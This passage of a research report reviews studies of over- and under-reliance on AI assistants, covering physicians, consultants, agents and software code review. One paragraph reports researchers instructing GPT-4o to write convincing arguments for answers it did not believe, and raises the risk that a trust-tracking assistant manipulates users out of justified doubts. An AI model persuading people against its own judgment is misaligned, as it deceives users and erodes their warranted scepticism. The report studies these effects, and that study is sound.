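| | Reasons for the answer, when trust was low | Reasons against the answer, when trust was high |
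|---|---|---|
| **Main target** | Under-reliance, down 13–31% | Over-reliance, down 10–23% |
| **Both errors combined** | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| **Final accuracy** | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

In at least some settings, the reasons did more than make people more or less willing to accept the AI's answers. At high trust, combined errors fell by as much as 36% in one setting, which is more than over-reliance fell in any setting. People in that setting must therefore also have rejected fewer right answers. The same reasoning applies at low trust, where combined errors fell by up to 38%.

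One possible explanation is that people could judge the quality of the reasons. When the right answer was that water dissolves salts so well because of its strong polarity, GPT-4o's best objection was that a low pH might help with certain salts. An objection to a wrong answer can be much stronger because it can point to the right one.

Showing the explanations every time worked less well. Always showing supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. On the science questions, with the assistant whose confidence was accurate, it also made people with low trust reject more right answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw an explanation every time saw so many misleading ones that they stopped believing them. With the overconfident assistant, always showing counterarguments made people with high trust less accurate than people who saw none.

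The researchers also used the science questions to test delays that added no information. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds after seeing the assistant's answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, displaying "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer did not help. This may be because a pause gives trusting users time to reconsider, whereas doubtful users seem to need a reason to change their minds.

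The last experiment used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which is small and now old. The model answered each science question ten times, and the researchers used the most common answer. When users' trust was high, they also saw the reasoning behind a different answer if the model had produced one.

At low trust, under-reliance was 44% with the adaptive model, compared with 65% with an ordinary one. At high trust, over-reliance was 42%, compared with 56%. Accuracy on disagreements at these moments was 68%, compared with 58%. Some of the benefit at high trust may have come from how the researchers chose the counterarguments. A counterargument could appear only when the model had given conflicting answers, so seeing one was a sign that the answer was uncertain.

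These gains are promising, but the evidence for them is thin. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 graduates, and even fewer made enough decisions at very low or very high trust. The assistant's behaviour could also affect people's later trust and therefore who remained in the low-trust and high-trust comparisons, so those comparisons lose some of the protection of random assignment. More reassuringly, in an experiment that combined supporting reasons with counterarguments, people who received both were the most accurate across all disagreements, regardless of their trust.

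The method would also be hard to use in an ordinary chatbot, because participants learned the right answer after every problem and kept rating their trust. Asking for the ratings barely affected accuracy (62% with them and 60% without), but users might not tolerate being asked after every answer. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from the interaction instead, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only .51 with people's ratings, and no method reliably identified moments of very high or very low trust.

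An assistant that becomes more persuasive whenever someone doubts it may also manipulate people by talking them out of justified doubts. Srinivasan and Thomason told GPT-4o to write a convincing case for any answer, even one it did not believe. They say they do not condone using such methods to mislead people, and they recommend telling users when an assistant is tracking their trust.

### How the methods compare

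The table compares these methods with two from earlier experiments. Each arrow points from the result without the method to the result with it. The percentages come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable. Those for trust-matched reasons come from the LLaMA test and cover only disagreements at very low or very high trust.

| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Final accuracy | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
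|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One instruction to be skeptical** | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% | No improvement | Almost none | Fairly good for this wording: four experiments, 131 people |
| **Making people think first** | 64% → 48% | About 28% → 33% | No significant change | A wait or extra step; feels more complex | Moderate: 199 people, simulated AI |
| **Questions about a plan's assumptions** | Fewer | Not a research question | Not a research question | Extra questions, but no added mental load | Limited: one experiment, 214 people |
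| **Paths that expose errors** | Fewer in large mazes | Not a main outcome | Higher in large mazes | Less effort than solving the maze | Good for mazes, indirect for chatbots |
| **Reasons matched to trust** | 56% → 42% | 65% → 44% | 58% → 68% | Rating trust and reading the reasons | Promising but weak: 20–30 people per group |
| **Ten-second pause at high trust** | Fewer | No separate result | Higher | Ten seconds per answer | Weak: one small experiment |
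| **Links to accurate sources** | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27% | 45% → 53% | Opening and reading the links | Moderate: 308 people, eight questions |
| **Reward and feedback together** | 80% → 58% | 12% → 8% | Higher | More effort; someone must know the right answers | Moderate: cannot separate the two |

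## Does the pattern hold in professional work?

Professionals both over-rely and under-rely on AI, much as people do in laboratory tasks. In one trial, doctors with training in AI scored lower when some of its advice was wrong, and in another, doctors gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. It is less clear how much trust contributes to this, because most studies of professionals measure the quality of the work or the amount of checking but not trust, and the large surveys of developers' trust don't measure the quality of their code.

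### Consultants with GPT-4

One of the first large workplace tests was a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Some had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and others worked without AI. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also chose one business problem that the model was likely to get wrong, and there the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

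Over-reliance is the obvious explanation, since many of these consultants could presumably have solved the problem alone. But the main comparison, between consultants with and without AI, doesn't show whether those who trusted the AI most were hurt most by using it.

GPT-4 is now old, and current models may well solve that problem. But later research still finds that the benefit of AI varies greatly with the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed developers at a software company until April 2026. After adopting AI, the developers submitted about 44% more code changes a month to new repositories (stores of code). In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12%, which was not statistically significant.

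### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, comes closest to repeating the laboratory experiments with professionals. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources.

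Half the physicians got ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered, and the other half got them with errors that the researchers had inserted into three. Three physicians who did not know who was in which group then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points.

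The advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger drop among those who did.

The researchers attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it may have come from a lack of good advice. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases. A physician who rejected every flawed recommendation would still have had no help on the three cases with flawed recommendations, and might have scored lower for that reason. With a third group working without AI, the researchers could have separated the effect of missing help from the harm done by bad advice.

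The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study that suggests the harm is real. In a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below its level without AI. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. That figure is probably an odds ratio, since the probability itself could rise tenfold only if fewer than one decision in ten had been accurate before.

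The trial in Pakistan also had no comparison group without the AI course, so it shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but not that training is useless. It measured only diagnostic outcomes, so it can't show whether the physicians misled by ChatGPT were the ones who trusted it most.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. There were again six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them contained errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. The second group scored significantly higher.

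The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it was the only one that differed from case to case.

### Doctors who gain little from a better model

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use a language model as well as conventional resources, and half had only the conventional ones. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

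If the physicians with the model had simply submitted its answers, they would have gained about 16 points instead of two. Many may have rejected good advice, which would be heavy under-reliance, but some may instead have left out details when they described a case to the model, or not asked it about every case. The scoring also gave credit for listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, which a model does readily but a physician with ten minutes per case may skip.

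Scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors rejected more of the assistant's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, which is more direct evidence that doubt plays a part.

Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites another randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It adds that the benefits may be greater when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. But if training works by making physicians more willing to use the model's answers, it would also lead to more harm when the model is wrong.

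### An assistant that plans and then acts

The output of an AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out tasks, is harder to judge than a diagnosis because the user has to assess a plan and then a series of actions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested such an agent with 248 crowd workers. They were not professionals, but the tasks were longer and more practical than trivia questions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a now very old model, and acted only in a simulation.

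The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out one action at a time. The researchers assigned participants to four groups: one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each action, one could do both, and one could only watch. At each stage, participants said whether they trusted the assistant to produce a correct outcome.

The table shows percentages for the six tasks. The column for trust in the plan combines responses from the 127 participants who could not edit the plan, so they all judged the same plans.

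| Task | Assistant's plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, user only watched | Correct result, user edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchanging currency** | Flawed | 84 | 0 | 13 |
| **Paying off a credit card** | Flawed | 84 | 78 | 75 |
| **Booking a TV repair** | Flawed | 94 | 44 | 52 |
| **Setting alarms** | Sound | 95 | 95 | 82 |
| **Booking flights** | Sound | 86 | 98 | 90 |
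| **Planning a trip to Japan** | Sound | 81 | 6 | 22 |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans as often as the sound ones, 87% of the time. The researchers suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. The currency plan, for example, combined two transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one.

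Some of this trust was more reasonable than the researchers' scoring implies. They counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan had any flaw, but the flawed credit-card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time. The plan for the trip to Japan had no flaw, but the assistant usually failed by choosing an itinerary that did not match the request. Users could not have foreseen that from the plan alone.

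Seeing the outcome helped only partly. In the currency task, the assistant never succeeded when it followed its own plan, but more than half the participants who had that plan still trusted the result.

Involving users produced gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. Editing the plans corrected a few currency transactions but damaged some sound plans, and significantly fewer alarms ended up correct. Supervising the actions significantly improved results on the Japan trip task, where users could reject the wrong itinerary. Across all six tasks, 54% of results were correct when users only watched and 56% when they could both edit and supervise, and the four groups did not differ significantly. More involved users also found the work more demanding and felt less confident.

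Trust predicted results poorly in this experiment. People who were generally more inclined to trust automation trusted the assistant much more (a rank correlation of .70) and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct (−.17), but their tasks succeeded about as often as other people's (.01). One reason may be that a quarter of the participants could only watch, so their trust could not affect the result.

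### What developers say about trust and checking

AI use is common among software developers, and so is distrust of it. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received over 49,000 responses to its 2025 survey, according to its announcement, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. Yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy, while 33% trusted it.

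Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) counts 30,903 responses. In nearly half of them, developers said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Only 6.6% said they trusted it for important decisions. These questions differ from the previous year's, so the answers don't show whether trust rose or fell. They suggest that many developers' trust depends on whether they can check the work and how serious a mistake would be.

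Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls developers' skepticism "a critical safeguard" in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*. Skepticism can be a safeguard only if skeptical developers check code more carefully or reject more bad code, and the survey measured neither.

TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports on a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-review tools, which received over 1,100 responses. In the survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record).

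These two figures imply that at least 48% of developers neither fully trusted AI code nor always checked it. This can be consistent, since a developer who expects the code to be right 95% of the time doesn't fully trust it but may sensibly skip the check on a throwaway script. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* overstates the result in its headline, which says that nearly half of developers don't check AI code at all. The 52% who don't always check include anyone who checks nine changes out of ten.

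In the survey, 38% of respondents also said that reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's, and 61% agreed that AI-generated code often looks correct but isn't reliable. Sonar has a commercial interest in such findings, and the figures are self-reported.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Company records show more directly how much people check. In June 2025, the technology chief of the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

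| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests per active developer a month** | 21 | 44 |
| **Reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
| **Reviewed with a comment written by a person** | 39% | 21% |
| **Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer** | 19% | 84% |
| **Merged** | 91% | 85% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. If these figures share a starting point, for every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. The number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, while the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

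There is reasonable evidence against a sudden, large increase in obviously broken code. He, Agarwal and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, and reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

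The stable merge rate and share of reverts are weak evidence that quality held up in other respects. When reviewers have become more lenient, bad changes can pass as easily as good ones, so a stable merge rate is little evidence of quality. The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays stable. By April 2026, reverts per developer had risen about 1.4 times, while all pull requests had risen about 1.8 times.

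Someone also has to notice a fault before reverting the code, and that becomes less likely as fewer people read it. Code that works today but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. He, Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, incidents or maintainability.

The study did not measure trust, so it can't show directly why reviewing became thinner. The records fit a shortage of time better than a growing trust in AI. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more comments. If reviewers had come to trust AI's code in particular, one would expect them to review it less than other code. (A silent approval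 may also follow a careful reading, so it doesn't prove that nobody checked.)

Broader data support the same pattern, but less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Pull requests with traceable AI use were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level where AI use was traceable and to 46% where it wasn't. Some pull requests in the second group probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

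In open-source projects, how carefully code is checked can depend on who submits it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is surprising because such contributors may know the code less well, but it could be sensible if they mostly submit small, safe changes.

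### Does expertise protect users?

Knowing the subject reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the clearest figures, which come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

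The table shows the percentage of mammograms each group classified correctly. The last column is an estimate that averages the first two, weighted by how many of those 40 mammograms each column covers.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

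Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestions were right, but when they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. This suggests they were better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, though they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have classified 70% of all the mammograms correctly, and only the very experienced group did better than that, by a very small margin.

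Other studies find effects in the same direction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that training was strongly protective among radiology residents (odds ratio 0.09), but only 20 residents took part. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed more often with wrong AI advice.

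In the experiment with the planning assistant, people who reported more experience with automated assistants trusted this one more and were slightly worse at judging whether its results were correct (−.20). By contrast, the knowledge workers in Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues' survey reported thinking more critically when they were confident in their own ability to do the task.

Expertise can also make people doubt too much. The professional forecasters studied by Logg and colleagues lost accuracy by discounting good advice from an algorithm. Veteran developers were especially skeptical of AI in the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, where 20% of them "highly" distrusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*. Whether their doubt improves their code depends on how often the AI is wrong in their work.

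The timing of the advice also matters. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians, like laypeople, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when the AI's explanation came first. Physicians may therefore make better use of their own knowledge if they form a view before seeing the recommendation, even though this takes longer.

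### Accountability and time for review

By the rule for checking, people should check more when they are accountable for mistakes, because an error would do them more harm, and less when their workload is heavy, because the time is harder to spare. The evidence on workload is fairly good. Reviewers at the software company did not comment on more pull requests when the total number grew. Research on automation bias in medicine also suggests that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

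It is unclear whether accountability makes professionals rely on AI more or less. He, Demartini and Gadiraju mention it as a reason people who say they trust an AI may still rely on their own judgment. Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite, that professionals may defer to an AI to avoid blame. Both are plausible. A doctor who must justify a diagnosis in person has a reason to check it, but one whose hospital expects staff to follow the system may feel safer agreeing with it. None of these studies varied how accountable professionals were and compared how much they checked.

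The targets an organisation sets may matter as much as whom it blames. The software company had a target for merged pull requests, which reviewers helped to meet by approving changes quickly, not by finding faults. He, Agarwal and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside those for output. They also advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.
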